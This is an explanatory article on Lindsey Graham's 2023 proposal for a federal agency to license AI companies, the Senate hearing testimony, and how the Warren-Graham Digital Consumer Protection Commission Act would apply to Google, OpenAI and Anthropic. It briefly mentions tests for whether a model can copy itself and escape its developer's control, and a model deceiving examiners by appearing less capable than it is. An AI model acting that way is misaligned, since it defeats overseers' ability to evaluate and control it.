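# Senator Lindsey Graham's proposal for a federal agency to license AI companies

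## What Graham proposed at the May 2023 hearing

On 16 May 2023 Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, proposed that the United States create a federal agency to license companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Developers would need a license, which the agency could revoke. He made the proposal in a few sentences while questioning witnesses at a Senate hearing. Ten weeks later Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, a bill that would have licensed the largest digital platforms.

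The hearing took place less than six months after OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT. It was the first in a planned series of AI hearings by the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Graham was not a member but attended as the senior Republican on the full Judiciary Committee. Three witnesses testified: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a long-standing critic of current AI methods. Fortune (2023) reported that day that there was no immediate sign of sweeping AI rules from Congress.

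Many of the senators' questions were about Section 230, the US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Congress passed it in 1996 to help a young industry grow. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he was not sure he was happy with the outcome, and mentioned child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales.

### From Section 230 to a license

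Graham started from the complaint that people harmed through online platforms cannot sue the companies that run them. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records his example. Bullies use an app to torment a child, although the app's terms of use promise to prevent bullying. The mother calls the company three times and hears nothing, the child dies by suicide, and the family cannot sue. Graham compared the law to letting a slander victim sue the slanderer but not the company that put the slander on its billboard.

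Graham asked whether the witnesses agreed that Congress should not give AI companies the kind of liability protection that Section 230 gives online platforms. Altman said yes. Marcus also supported liability, as did Montgomery if a company had failed to take reasonable care. Marcus added that reproducing content differs from generating it, which matters because Section 230 protects a company from liability for other people's words, and a chatbot composes its own. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the protection and wanted a new legal framework. Marcus said later in the hearing that, as far as he knew, it was still uncertain whether Section 230 applied.

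Graham then listed three established ways to protect consumers from a product: statutes, the courts and agencies. He said that no such statutes existed for AI, and that the courts might be open to its victims, as they had not been to victims of social media. That left agencies. Hawley had opened by asking whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Graham replied that the bomb had put a cloud over humanity, while nuclear power might help against climate change. Building a nuclear plant requires a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency for civilian nuclear safety, which also governs how companies build the plants. Graham wanted an equivalent for AI, an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", which he joked would be easy to create.

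In his last example, Graham said that a person who falls from a defective ladder can sue the manufacturer, but that there are also standards for making ladders. The agency would therefore work alongside lawsuits. Graham then suggested that the committee empower an agency that issues AI companies a license "and can take it away". He suggested that a company would have a reason to get things right if it could lose its business. Altman said that an agency should clearly have this power.

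Graham warned that a world organization for AI would never quite work if it did nothing about China. Altman answered that a world organization might not be necessary but that some set of controls with global effect was. Earlier, he had told Durbin that the United States might achieve this through its leverage over developers elsewhere, since training the most advanced models depends on a limited supply of specialized chips. Neither Graham nor Altman explained what a domestic license would contribute. The United States could require one from any foreign company that offers a product to Americans, but that would not cover a model that a Chinese developer trains and uses in China. It would not cover military use either, which was the subject of Graham's final question. Altman said that AI could let a drone select its own target and that "we shouldn't allow that".

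### How the witnesses answered

Altman agreed with Graham that an agency should license AI companies and be able to revoke a license as a sanction. Altman had raised licensing first, when his opening statement suggested licensing and testing requirements for AI models "above a threshold of capabilities". Graham added revocation and the comparison with nuclear plants. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, later asked each witness for two or three specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability, revoke licenses and enforce safety standards. The standards would consist of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's control, and independent auditors would check compliance.

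The capability threshold makes this license much narrower than the one Graham described. He had asked about "these tools you're creating", which at the time meant ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that he wanted licensing as models approached artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the mental work people can), not for what they could do then.

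Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman to say where the line would fall. Altman said it would be easiest to base the line on the amount of computing power that goes into a model, with a limit that could change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to base it on what a model can do, which is harder but more accurate. Off the cuff, he gave the examples of a model that can influence a person's behavior or beliefs and a model that could help create novel biological agents. The first example is hard to reconcile with what he told Hirono. Altman had already told Hawley that these models' ability to persuade and manipulate was one of his greatest concerns, so a test of persuasion might have covered GPT-4 immediately.

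In *Questions for the Record*, written answers dated 22 June, five weeks after the hearing, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, a position he later retreated from. He compared the license to those in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and suggested that holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt advanced security measures. The models to be covered were still undefined, and he listed how to define them and how to avoid burdening smaller firms as open questions.

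Marcus answered "Absolutely" when Graham asked about an agency. He wanted licensing to work like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval of new medicines before they go on sale. To get a license, a developer would have to present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge whether it was good enough. Marcus cited Auto-GPT as an example, a free program that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code. People outside OpenAI built it soon after the company let ChatGPT connect to other software. Marcus said an external agency should ask for reassurance about cybersecurity before such a product comes out.

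Marcus would have based oversight on the number of users, whereas Altman would have based it on capability. Marcus was not asking to stop research, and he could accept releases to one million or even ten million people, since these might expose problems early. He was concerned about a release to 100 million people with no outside review. Marcus's *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), dated 13 June, proposes little more than simple registration for small research deployments, while reviewers of a large deployment could demand more data and further safeguards. Auditing would continue after release. At the hearing he had also asked for authority to "call things back". The replies also use "licensing" in a second sense. Marcus wanted licenses and watermarks (hidden marks that identify a system's output) on all deployed generative AI so that investigators could trace harm to its source, a requirement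 that would reach far more companies than a safety review of the largest releases.

Montgomery was the only witness to disagree with Graham. Asked about a new agency, she said there were "some nuances" and that government should build on what it already had. When Graham pressed her, she said, "I don't think so." Asked whether a company should need a license to produce AI tools, she replied, "some of them, potentially, yes". Graham said he could not understand how anyone could think there was no need for an agency to deal with perhaps the most transformative technology ever.

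Graham interrupted IBM's Christina Montgomery several times, and her reasoning is clearer elsewhere in the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. IBM wanted "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI and the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She told Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that regulators already had authority in their own fields and that waiting for a new agency could delay action on present harms. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble monitoring agency, she said, "Oh, absolutely." But when he asked whether Congress should design one, she spoke mainly about giving government the necessary skills and resources. In an opinion piece for The Hill, she again opposed a new AI regulator outright, arguing that it would take years to create, lack expertise in the industries it oversaw and add to existing overlaps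 in authority.

Several senators joined Graham in supporting an agency. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said that Congress could not keep up with technology and "absolutely" had to have an agency. He repeated the nuclear comparison and added independent testing. Booker noted that the country has several federal regulators for cars. The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency. But support for an agency was wider than support for a license. Hirono said that she could not yet picture a licensing scheme that could cover such a vast technology.

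### What the proposal left open

Graham did not settle who would need a license. He asked Altman about licensing tools, asked Montgomery about a license to produce a tool, and then spoke of licensing "them", meaning the companies. Revoking a product's license would remove one model from the market, while revoking a company's license would close the company, which is the threat Graham seemed to have in mind. He also did not say whether every developer would need a license or only some, or whether a small firm that builds an app on OpenAI's model would need its own.

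Graham also did not say what test an applicant would have to pass. The nuclear comparison is weakest here, because a regulator can check a reactor design against established engineering standards. In June 2023 Altman still described standardized tests for dangerous capabilities as a subject of active research. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, written in the week of the hearing, argued that Republicans and Democrats would disagree about what counts as misinformation. It also argued that requiring a license to generate political speech with AI would probably violate the First Amendment, since courts rarely let government demand permission before someone speaks. It added that an AI dangerous enough to worry Altman might trick its examiners by appearing less capable than it was, and that a model that is harmless alone can become part of a dangerous system. The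 free speech problem is serious for a test of what a chatbot may say about elections and much less serious for a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but a model might deceive its examiners in either test.

Graham was vaguest about revoking licenses. He did not say whether one serious accident would be enough, or whether the agency would need a pattern of violations, a failed audit or a refusal to cooperate. He also did not describe an appeals process or say what would happen to the people and businesses that relied on a model if its developer lost its license.

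### The objections and the replies to them

Hawley doubted that an agency would stay independent. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", a problem known as regulatory capture, and that this had been the country's history for a hundred years. Marcus, who wanted an agency, warned Welch of the same danger, saying that government might appear to act while nothing really happened, and that the rules might serve only to keep small competitors out. The companies' enthusiasm for regulation gave the worry some force. Durbin could not recall another time when large companies had come to the Senate and pleaded for regulation, and according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, Brad Smith, the president of OpenAI's backer Microsoft, echoed Altman's call for licensing within days. Marcus gave the hearing's best answer to this worry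 when he insisted that scientists from outside the companies have access to the systems before release. That would make an agency less reliant on what developers told it, but a few rich companies could still put pressure on the officials who make the decision.

Hawley proposed that Congress instead create a federal right of action, so that anyone harmed by generative AI, for example by false medical or election information, could sue alone or in a class action. When Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue, Hawley replied that no federal law guaranteed them the chance. Marcus did not want to take lawsuits away, but he thought they were too slow, since a case can last a decade or more. He also thought they were poorly suited to harms such as billions of pieces of misinformation, where it is unclear which laws apply. Hawley answered that companies respond to the threat of a suit long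 before a verdict, and asked how IBM would like to face one for $100 billion. He had a point about incentives, which Graham's ladder example also relied on. But people can sue only after someone has been harmed, and Graham admired nuclear licensing because the regulator acts before anyone builds the plant.

Understanding AI warned that a licensing regime might also entrench Google and OpenAI by making it harder for startups to create their own models. Altman offered his capability threshold as the remedy. He said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and leave room for startups, independent researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and change. The threshold would protect startups that stayed below it, but one that tried to match the leaders would need the license and would have far less money to cover the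 costs.

Revocation poses an additional problem for open-source developers, because an agency cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If the agency therefore refused to license such models from the start, advanced open models would disappear from the legal market. Stability AI's *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight*, a summary of the company's letter to the subcommittee, argued that open models foster competition and help safety because the public can examine them. This supports treating openness as a benefit in a safety review, but it does not address how an agency could recall a model.

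Blumenthal had practical doubts, saying that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and, above all, scientific expertise. He said he could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and his examples included the FDA, the agency Marcus wanted to copy. Marcus had already told Durbin that the need for expertise was a reason to have a single body, preferably at Cabinet level, because there were too many risks and too much information for existing agencies to follow separately. The lack of resources also counts against Montgomery's plan, since she agreed with Coons that existing regulators were short of both resources and legal powers.

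In the Center for Data Innovation's *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision Making* (2023), a statement issued on the day of the hearing, the policy analyst Hodan Omaar called the licensing idea "seriously flawed". Omaar argued that regulators need to know their industries, and that harm in consumer finance is not the same as harm elsewhere. Hirono had argued the opposite to Montgomery, saying that rules for particular uses will struggle with a general-purpose tool, since the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud. Each argument is sound for part of the problem. A bank regulator is better placed to judge an automated loan decision, but no industry regulator is responsible for checking a general-purpose model before its release.

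Durbin said at the hearing that he hoped for a "great U.S. agency", but he did not expect one soon. That week, he told Bloomberg Government that Congress takes too much time and is reluctant to gather the resources for something so challenging (*AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve*).

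## How the license in the Warren-Graham bill would have worked

Graham and Warren introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act on 27 July 2023. Graham had wanted to license technology companies since before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In September 2022, he said he was working with Warren and Hawley on a new regulator. According to The Washington Times (2022), one option was to license social media companies and revoke their licenses if they censored too much content or failed to stop crime and foreign interference. Graham pointed out that real estate agents need a license too.

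The two senators stressed different reasons for the Act. In *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), a press release from Warren's office, Warren accused big tech companies of exploiting consumers' data, invading privacy, threatening national security and stamping out competition. Graham spoke of families who felt helpless, bullied children who had killed themselves and social media companies that "look the other way". He had made the same complaint at the May 2023 hearing. Neither senator mentioned AI in their statements.

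They also published a joint article in The New York Times that day, writing that "nobody elected Big Tech executives to govern anything." *Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham Will Break the Internet* (Wolfe, 2023), a hostile reply in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes much of their case. The senators complained that protection from lawsuits lets platforms "operate without accountability", that Google's search engine favors Google's own travel services, and that Amazon uses data from small sellers to compete with them. They promised a "nimble" regulator, using Graham's word from the hearing.

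The Act's duties fell under four headings. The transparency rules would have required dominant platforms (the very largest digital services) to publish their terms of service, explain within 24 hours why they had restricted a user's post, and hear appeals. The competition rules would have barred them from favoring their own products and let the government review their mergers, including past ones. The privacy rules would have given people access to their data, limited targeted advertising, and required companies of any size to reduce harms such as cyberbullying. The national security rules would have required a dominant platform to have a US owner or subsidiary and to label posts by bots.

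### The Commission

A new agency, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission, would enforce these duties. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) would have the president appoint five commissioners with the Senate's consent. They would serve five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The president could remove a commissioner only for neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. While serving, commissioners could not own shares in a platform company or work for one. These rules partly address Hawley's worry about regulatory capture, but they would not restrict the jobs commissioners could take afterwards.

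The Act would have authorized $500 million a year for the Commission, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The Commission could also have spent any penalties and settlements it did not return to consumers. Blumenthal had said at the hearing that an agency without money would be useless. This second source of money would have helped, but it would also have given the Commission a financial interest in large fines.

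In 2023 a Supreme Court precedent supported the limits on removal. In Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), the Court had ruled that Congress could restrict the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in Trump v. Slaughter on 29 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress can probably no longer protect members of commissions from removal if those commissions exercise executive power, which includes issuing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing in federal court. The Commission would have done all three. On the same day, the Court upheld similar protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, but it relied on the bank's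 "distinct historical tradition", which a new technology regulator would not have.

If Congress passed the Act unchanged today, a president could therefore probably dismiss commissioners at will. The Commission itself might well survive, since the Act has a severability clause, which is meant to preserve the rest of a law when a court strikes down part of it. The limit of three members per party would then offer little protection. Three commissioners make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. A president could dismiss the two commissioners from the other party and leave their seats empty, and two of the remaining three could then vote to revoke a company's license.

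The official who would start a revocation, the director of the Commission's licensing office, would be no more secure in the job. The president would appoint the director for four years, without Senate consent, and could remove the director only for cause. The Court left open how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials from removal, but its earlier exception covered only those with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. The director would run an office, so might not qualify. The Congressional Research Service lists a supermajority rule among Congress's options. If revocation took four votes, at least one commissioner from outside the president's party would have to agree, but a few empty seats would make revocation impossible.

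### Getting and keeping a license

Lenhart (2023) observed in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things* that most of the Act's policies resembled those in earlier bills. The license was the main exception, and the Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* named it as one of the features that made the Act unique among that summer's technology bills.

The license was modeled on the federal charter in a broader corporate bill that Warren first introduced in 2018. A later version, the U.S. Senate's *Accountable Capitalism Act* (2020), would have required every company with more than $1 billion in annual receipts to obtain a charter. A company without one would have lost its corporate status under federal law. The Warren-Graham bill of 2023 reused much of this wording, but it changed "charter" to "license" and covered dominant platforms instead of large companies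 in general. This helps explain why the license resembles a permit to exist as a company more than a safety approval.

The license would belong to the company that owns or controls a platform, which settles a question Graham had left open at the hearing. Once the Commission designates a platform as dominant, its Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms (the Licensing Office) "shall grant" the platform's operator a license. The Licensing Office would review applications, but the Act sets no standard for applicants to meet. An operator without a license could not operate as a corporation for the purposes of federal law.

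The Act names only one ground for refusing a license, and it applies to foreign applicants. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body that reviews foreign investments for security risks, would examine each of their applications. If the committee found that a license threatened to impair national security, the Licensing Office would have to refuse it.

Under the Act, a company would receive its license because it was large, and could then release new products without asking the Licensing Office. This is very different from the advance review that Graham admired in nuclear licensing and that Marcus wanted for large AI releases. Lenhart, a former technology adviser in the House of Representatives, called the Act the first outline of an agency that would review products before they reach consumers, but the text does not support that description.

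Once a company was licensed, its chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information security officer would jointly certify each year that it complied with the transparency, competition, privacy and national security rules. An executive who knowingly signed a false certificate could face a fine of up to $10 million, up to five years in prison, or both. This personal liability would give executives a strong reason to check what their staff told them. But the certificate would cover only compliance with the Act, so an executive could truthfully sign it for a company whose product was dangerous but broke none of the Act's rules.

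The license had no expiry date. A company whose platform no longer met the size tests could ask the Commission to remove its designation, and the Commission would have 120 days to decide. If it agreed, the Licensing Office would have to rescind the license. The company would no longer need a license, so rescission would not be a punishment.

### How a company could lose its license

To revoke a company's license as a penalty for misconduct, the Licensing Office would first petition the Commission. The company would then have 180 days to explain why it should keep its license. The Commission would have to rule within 180 days of the company's response, or of the response deadline if the company did not respond. If the Commission granted the petition, the company would keep its license for one more year.

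| Step | Time allowed | Latest day, counting from the petition |
|---|---|---|
| Company responds | 180 days | Day 180 |
| Commission rules | 180 more days | Day 360 |
| Revocation takes effect, without court review | 1 year after the ruling | Day 725 |

The process would take about two years if every step took as long as the deadlines allowed. A company that responded on day 30 would bring the deadline for a ruling forward to day 210, so it would have good reason to wait. The company could also go to court within 90 days of losing, and the final year would then start only when the Commission determined that court review would not overturn its decision. If the company sued on the last possible day and the case took a year, revocation would take effect on day 1,180, more than three years after the petition.

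In deciding whether to revoke a license, the Commission would have to consider two factors. One is whether the company "has engaged in repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that significantly harmed its users, employees, shareholders or business partners, or the communities where it does business. The misconduct could break any law, including the Act itself. The other is whether the company has failed to address the causes, for example by dismissing the executives responsible. *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*, a one-page summary from Senator Graham's office, says that platforms would risk their license "if they repeatedly violate the law". This makes revocation sound easier than it would be, because a company that broke the law often but then fired the responsible executives would have a good defense.

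The drafting leaves some doubt about how firm these limits are. The Commission "shall consider" both factors and "may" then grant the petition, but the Act does not explicitly require both to be present. The misconduct factor is also "subject to paragraph (4)", but its subsection has no paragraph (4). A company whose survival was at stake would have challenged both points in court.

At the hearing, Graham did not say whether one serious accident would be enough to revoke a license. Under the Act it normally would not have been, because the misconduct had to be both repeated and illegal. An AI developer that broke no law would have kept its license even if its model caused a catastrophe.

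A company that lost its license would no longer count as a corporation under federal law and could not operate in the United States. The Act includes no plan for the people and businesses that depend on the company's services. The final year would give them time to leave and the company time to sell its platform. The platform would still be dominant under a new owner, and the Licensing Office would have to license that owner unless the national security review went against it. Revocation might therefore force a sale more often than it closed a service.

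### Fines and other penalties

The Commission would have had faster ways to punish a company. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, it could order the company to stop a practice and fine it up to 15 percent of its parent company's annual revenue, or $15 billion for a parent with revenue of $100 billion. It could also make the company give up its illegal profits and compensate the people it had harmed, and bar it from federal contracts for three to seven years.

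The Commission could also have barred individuals who violated the Act from working in the same market, and could have made a company's top executives personally liable for damages and penalties.

The bill set a separate fine for data breaches of $150 for each person affected, $50 of which would go to that person. A breach that affected 100 million people could cost a company $15 billion. The total could reach half of the parent company's annual revenue, or three quarters if the company failed to report the breach within 30 days. A company that had followed the Act's security rules would not be fined.

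These fines would have been large enough to matter to any company, and an appeal would not have automatically suspended them. The Commission could also have asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops a practice while the case continues. That would have been its best tool in an emergency, because revocation could not have taken effect until at least a year after the ruling.

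State attorneys general could also sue, as could private individuals under many of the Act's provisions. Hawley had asked at the hearing for a federal right to sue over harm from generative AI. The Act would have created a right to sue over violations of its own rules, including the duty to reduce harms such as cyberbullying. The mother in Graham's example might then have had a case. The Act closely followed Graham's view that an agency should work alongside lawsuits.

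### Criticism of the Act and the replies

Eight organizations endorsed the Act: the Center for American Progress, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media, the Open Markets Institute, Color of Change, the American Economic Liberties Project, Raven and Accountable Tech. Most of their statements were about competition, privacy and children's safety. Senator Warren's office published statements from nine supporters, and only Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, mentioned the license.

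Critics objected most often that the license would threaten free speech. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that licensing would expose platforms to "all types of political interference" and cited evidence that government agencies had already tried to influence political speech online (ITIF, 2023). NetChoice, a trade association for online companies, warned that regulators could threaten to withhold or revoke a license when they disliked a platform's content. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan Big Tech bill would open the door to more censorship* made a similar argument.

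The threat to revoke a license would have been more serious than the threat to withhold one, which was mostly empty because the Licensing Office had to grant a license to every American operator. The transparency rules covered published terms, notices and appeals, so they would not have let the Commission decide which posts stay up. The privacy rules went further. As Lenhart noted, companies would have had to reduce the risk of emotional and other harms from "materials on, or engagement with" their platforms, and officials could have used so broad a duty to push for the removal of legal speech. Officials could also have pressed companies to remove less. Graham himself suggested in 2022 that companies might lose a license for censoring too much.

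The senators replied in their article that the regulator would "promote free speech" and be independent and bipartisan. This was a reasonable answer in 2023, but Trump v. Slaughter has since badly weakened it, because a president who can dismiss commissioners can also tell them which companies to pursue.

The second complaint was that the Commission would duplicate existing agencies. Techdirt's *Senators Warren & Graham Want To Create New Online Speech Police Commission* welcomed the Act's bans on noncompete and no-poach agreements, which restrict workers from changing employers, but called other parts unconstitutional and said that most of the Commission's work already belonged to the FTC. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, said the new agency would bring extra costs and overlapping authority. Thierer, in *A Bipartisan Plan to Limit Big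 Tech*, a letter to The New York Times, agreed that many agencies already oversaw these issues and added that licensing would stall American AI and help China. His argument about stalling AI applies much better to a license that a developer needs before release than to the one in this bill.

Supporters answered that divided oversight was the problem. Graham, Warren, Welch and Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, made this case in a letter to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader (Bennet, Welch and colleagues, 2024). Bennet and Welch had their own bill for a digital regulator. The four senators argued that separate policies on privacy, competition and safety would leave gaps for rich companies to exploit. They noted that Congress had created specialized agencies for food and drugs in 1906, communications in 1934 and aviation in 1958.

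The history is a fair argument for a specialized agency, but the Act would not have ended the division that the senators complained about. The FTC would have enforced the competition and privacy rules alongside the Commission, and the Justice Department would also have enforced the competition rules. The Act would have required the agencies to sign cooperation agreements within 180 days but left each free to act alone. A company accused of favoring its own products could have faced three federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs over the same conduct.

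The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *No, We Don't Need Federal Licenses for Big Tech* criticized the severity of revocation before the Warren-Graham bill existed. It was responding to Graham's 2022 plan, which it judged by Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act. Under that bill, a single official could revoke a company's charter, and the institute said that only an act of Congress could reverse the decision. It predicted "regulation by shakedown", since a company would agree to almost anything to avoid being dissolved.

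The 2023 Act fixed several of these faults. A commission would decide whether to revoke a license, the company would have half a year to respond, and a court could review the decision. The earlier bill would also have let state attorneys general petition for revocation, according to a summary from Senator Warren's office, but under the Act only the Licensing Office could. But the Competitive Enterprise Institute had also warned that even an unsuccessful review could sink a company's share price, and the Act's safeguards would not prevent that. The Licensing Office could file a petition without first proving anything, and the company might then wait most of a year for a ruling.

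## Whether the bill would have covered AI companies

The Act would have required an AI developer to get a license only if it ran a large enough platform and the Commission designated that platform as dominant. The abilities of the developer's models would not have affected whether it needed a license.

### Whether a chatbot is a platform

The definition of a platform, which Lenhart quotes in full, starts with a broad list: a website, an app, an operating system, an advertising exchange, a "digital assistant, or other digital service". A service on that list is a platform if it does at least one of three things:

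- It lets users create content that other users can view, or interact with other content on the service.
- It helps consumers or businesses that it does not control to trade products or services.
- It allows "searches or queries that access or display a large volume of information".

A chatbot fits the first description poorly because conversations with it are normally private. The phrase "interact with other content" might cover chatbots, but it is broad enough to cover most software too. The second description suits marketplaces such as Amazon. A chatbot would meet it only if it carried advertising or helped people buy things from other companies.

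That leaves the third, which Lenhart thought would probably include generative AI tools. People send queries to chatbots, but it is less clear that a model accesses "a large volume of information" when it answers from what it learned in training and displays two sentences. The Commission could have argued that the training data was a large volume of information, and a developer could have replied that the model no longer accesses that data. There is little doubt about chatbots that search the web before answering. Most leading chatbots now do this, so the definition covers them more clearly than it did in 2023.

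It is harder to tell whether the bill would have covered developers that do not run a chatbot. Some sell access to a model that other companies build into their products, in which case the platform might be the customer's app. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, other people run the services that use it, so the developer may have no platform.

### The size tests

The size tests depend on whether the platform's owner is publicly traded. If it is, the platform must have at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 monthly business users in the United States. It must also have either a billion monthly users worldwide or an owner with more than $550 billion in annual US sales or in average market value over 180 days. Hardly any company sells that much in the United States, so in practice the market value would matter most.

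A private company has no share price from which to calculate a market value. The Act sets the financial threshold at $30 billion for privately owned platforms, compared with $550 billion for those owned by public companies. Either kind of platform could instead qualify by having a billion users worldwide.

The platform must also be a "critical trading partner", which the U.S. Senate text defines as an entity that can "restrict or impede" a business's access to its customers or to a tool it needs to serve them. Amazon, for example, can cut a seller off from shoppers. An AI developer can similarly cut a startup off from the model its product runs on, so the largest developers would probably qualify. A chatbot that people used only for personal tasks, such as homework, might not.

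A platform that passed all these tests would still not be dominant until the Commission designated it.

### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google would have needed a license even if it had never built a chatbot. Its parent company, Alphabet, was publicly traded in July 2023 and worth well over $1 trillion, and Google's search engine had far more users than the Act required. The summary from Senator Lindsey Graham's office names Google, Facebook and Amazon as the kind of platform the bill was meant to police. Because the license would have belonged to the company as a whole, illegal conduct in Google's AI business could have counted toward revoking it. Google's chatbot, Gemini, would now probably pass the US user test on its own. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 27.4% of US internet users will use Gemini in 2026. The country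 has roughly 300 million internet users, so that is about 82 million people.

In July 2023, OpenAI was a private company below the $30 billion threshold, and it did not have a billion users. It is uncertain whether ChatGPT had 50 million monthly users in the United States, or how many American businesses would have counted as business users. On its own figures, OpenAI would not have needed a license, although its chief executive had asked for licensing ten weeks earlier.

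Microsoft's ties to OpenAI could change this answer. Under the Act, a company controls another if it has a right to at least 25 percent of the other's profits, and press reports in 2023 put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's future profits well above that. If the Commission had treated Microsoft as controlling ChatGPT, the financial test would have been easily met, because Microsoft is publicly traded and was worth more than $2 trillion. Only the number of US users and the trading partner test would have remained in doubt.

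OpenAI is still private. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that the chief financial officer had given staff that timetable. But the company would no longer need to be as large as Microsoft to qualify. Emarketer forecasts that 36.6% of US internet users, or about 110 million people, will use ChatGPT. OpenAI announced 900 million weekly users worldwide in early 2026, and since more people use a service in a month than in a week, ChatGPT has very likely passed a billion monthly users. OpenAI would probably need a license today.

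Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, would have met none of the bill's size tests. It was a private company in July 2023 and had opened Claude to the general public only that month.

The Act would probably not require Anthropic to hold a license yet, although it is one of the most valuable companies in the world. It went public on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion as its share price rose (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). But the market value test needs a 180-day average, and Anthropic will not have traded for 180 days until May 2027. The company reported revenue of $16.3 billion in its prospectus (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026), which is far too low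 to qualify on sales instead.

Anthropic might not need a license after May either, because Claude has few consumer users. Emarketer expects 5.4% of US internet users, or about 16 million people, to use it this year, which is less than a third of the number required. Anthropic would have to qualify through its business users. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an article on an investment website, puts its business customers at more than 300,000 worldwide. If a third of them were American and active each month, Anthropic would reach the 100,000 required.

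Some of Anthropic's business customers may not count as business users under the Act, which defines a business user as someone who uses a platform "for the sale or provision of products or services". A company that sells an app built on Claude clearly qualifies, but one whose accountants use Claude to check spreadsheets may not. The test counts users regardless of how much they pay. Rijo (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that 11,900 customers each spend more than $100,000. Under the Act, each would count the same as a shop that pays for one subscription.

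| Company and date | Publicly traded? | Enough US users? | Large enough owner, or a billion users? | License needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, July 2023 | Yes | Yes, through search | Yes | Yes |
| Google, December 2026 | Yes | Yes, through search and probably Gemini | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | No | Uncertain | Only if Microsoft controlled it | Uncertain |
| OpenAI, December 2026 | No | Yes | Very likely | Probably |
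| Anthropic, July 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, December 2026 | Yes, since 19 November | Uncertain, depends on business users | Not before May 2027 | Probably not yet |

A size test works poorly for the dangers that Altman described, because a single user could be enough to turn a model's knowledge of biology into a weapon. Anthropic competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models, and it had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Altman's capability threshold would treat the two companies alike. Under the Act, OpenAI would probably need a license and Anthropic might not, because more Americans chat with ChatGPT than with Claude. A developer that sold a very capable model to a few hundred companies would be even less likely to need one, and a model used only internally would have no outside users to count.

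The number of users is a better guide to the harms Graham had described, such as bullying, which grow with a platform's audience. Marcus had also wanted to use the number of users, but he wanted the review to happen before a large release. Under the Act, a new service would need a license only after it had gained 50 million users.

### What the Act contains on AI

The Act mentions AI in only a few places. It defines an algorithm as a computational process that uses machine learning, statistics or other AI techniques to make or assist decisions, generate content, or rank and select information. The reference to generating content covers chatbots and image generators. The definition also covers a process "as it evolves over time", so a company could not escape a rule about an algorithm by updating the model.

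The Commission could also have required companies to notify it of AI processes they offered to the public, and an advisory board would have given it expert advice on AI. Notification comes closest to what the witnesses had asked for, since both Altman and Marcus supported some form of registration. Through it, the Commission would have learned which products existed and its investigators could then have looked into them, but it would not have let the Commission approve or reject products before release.

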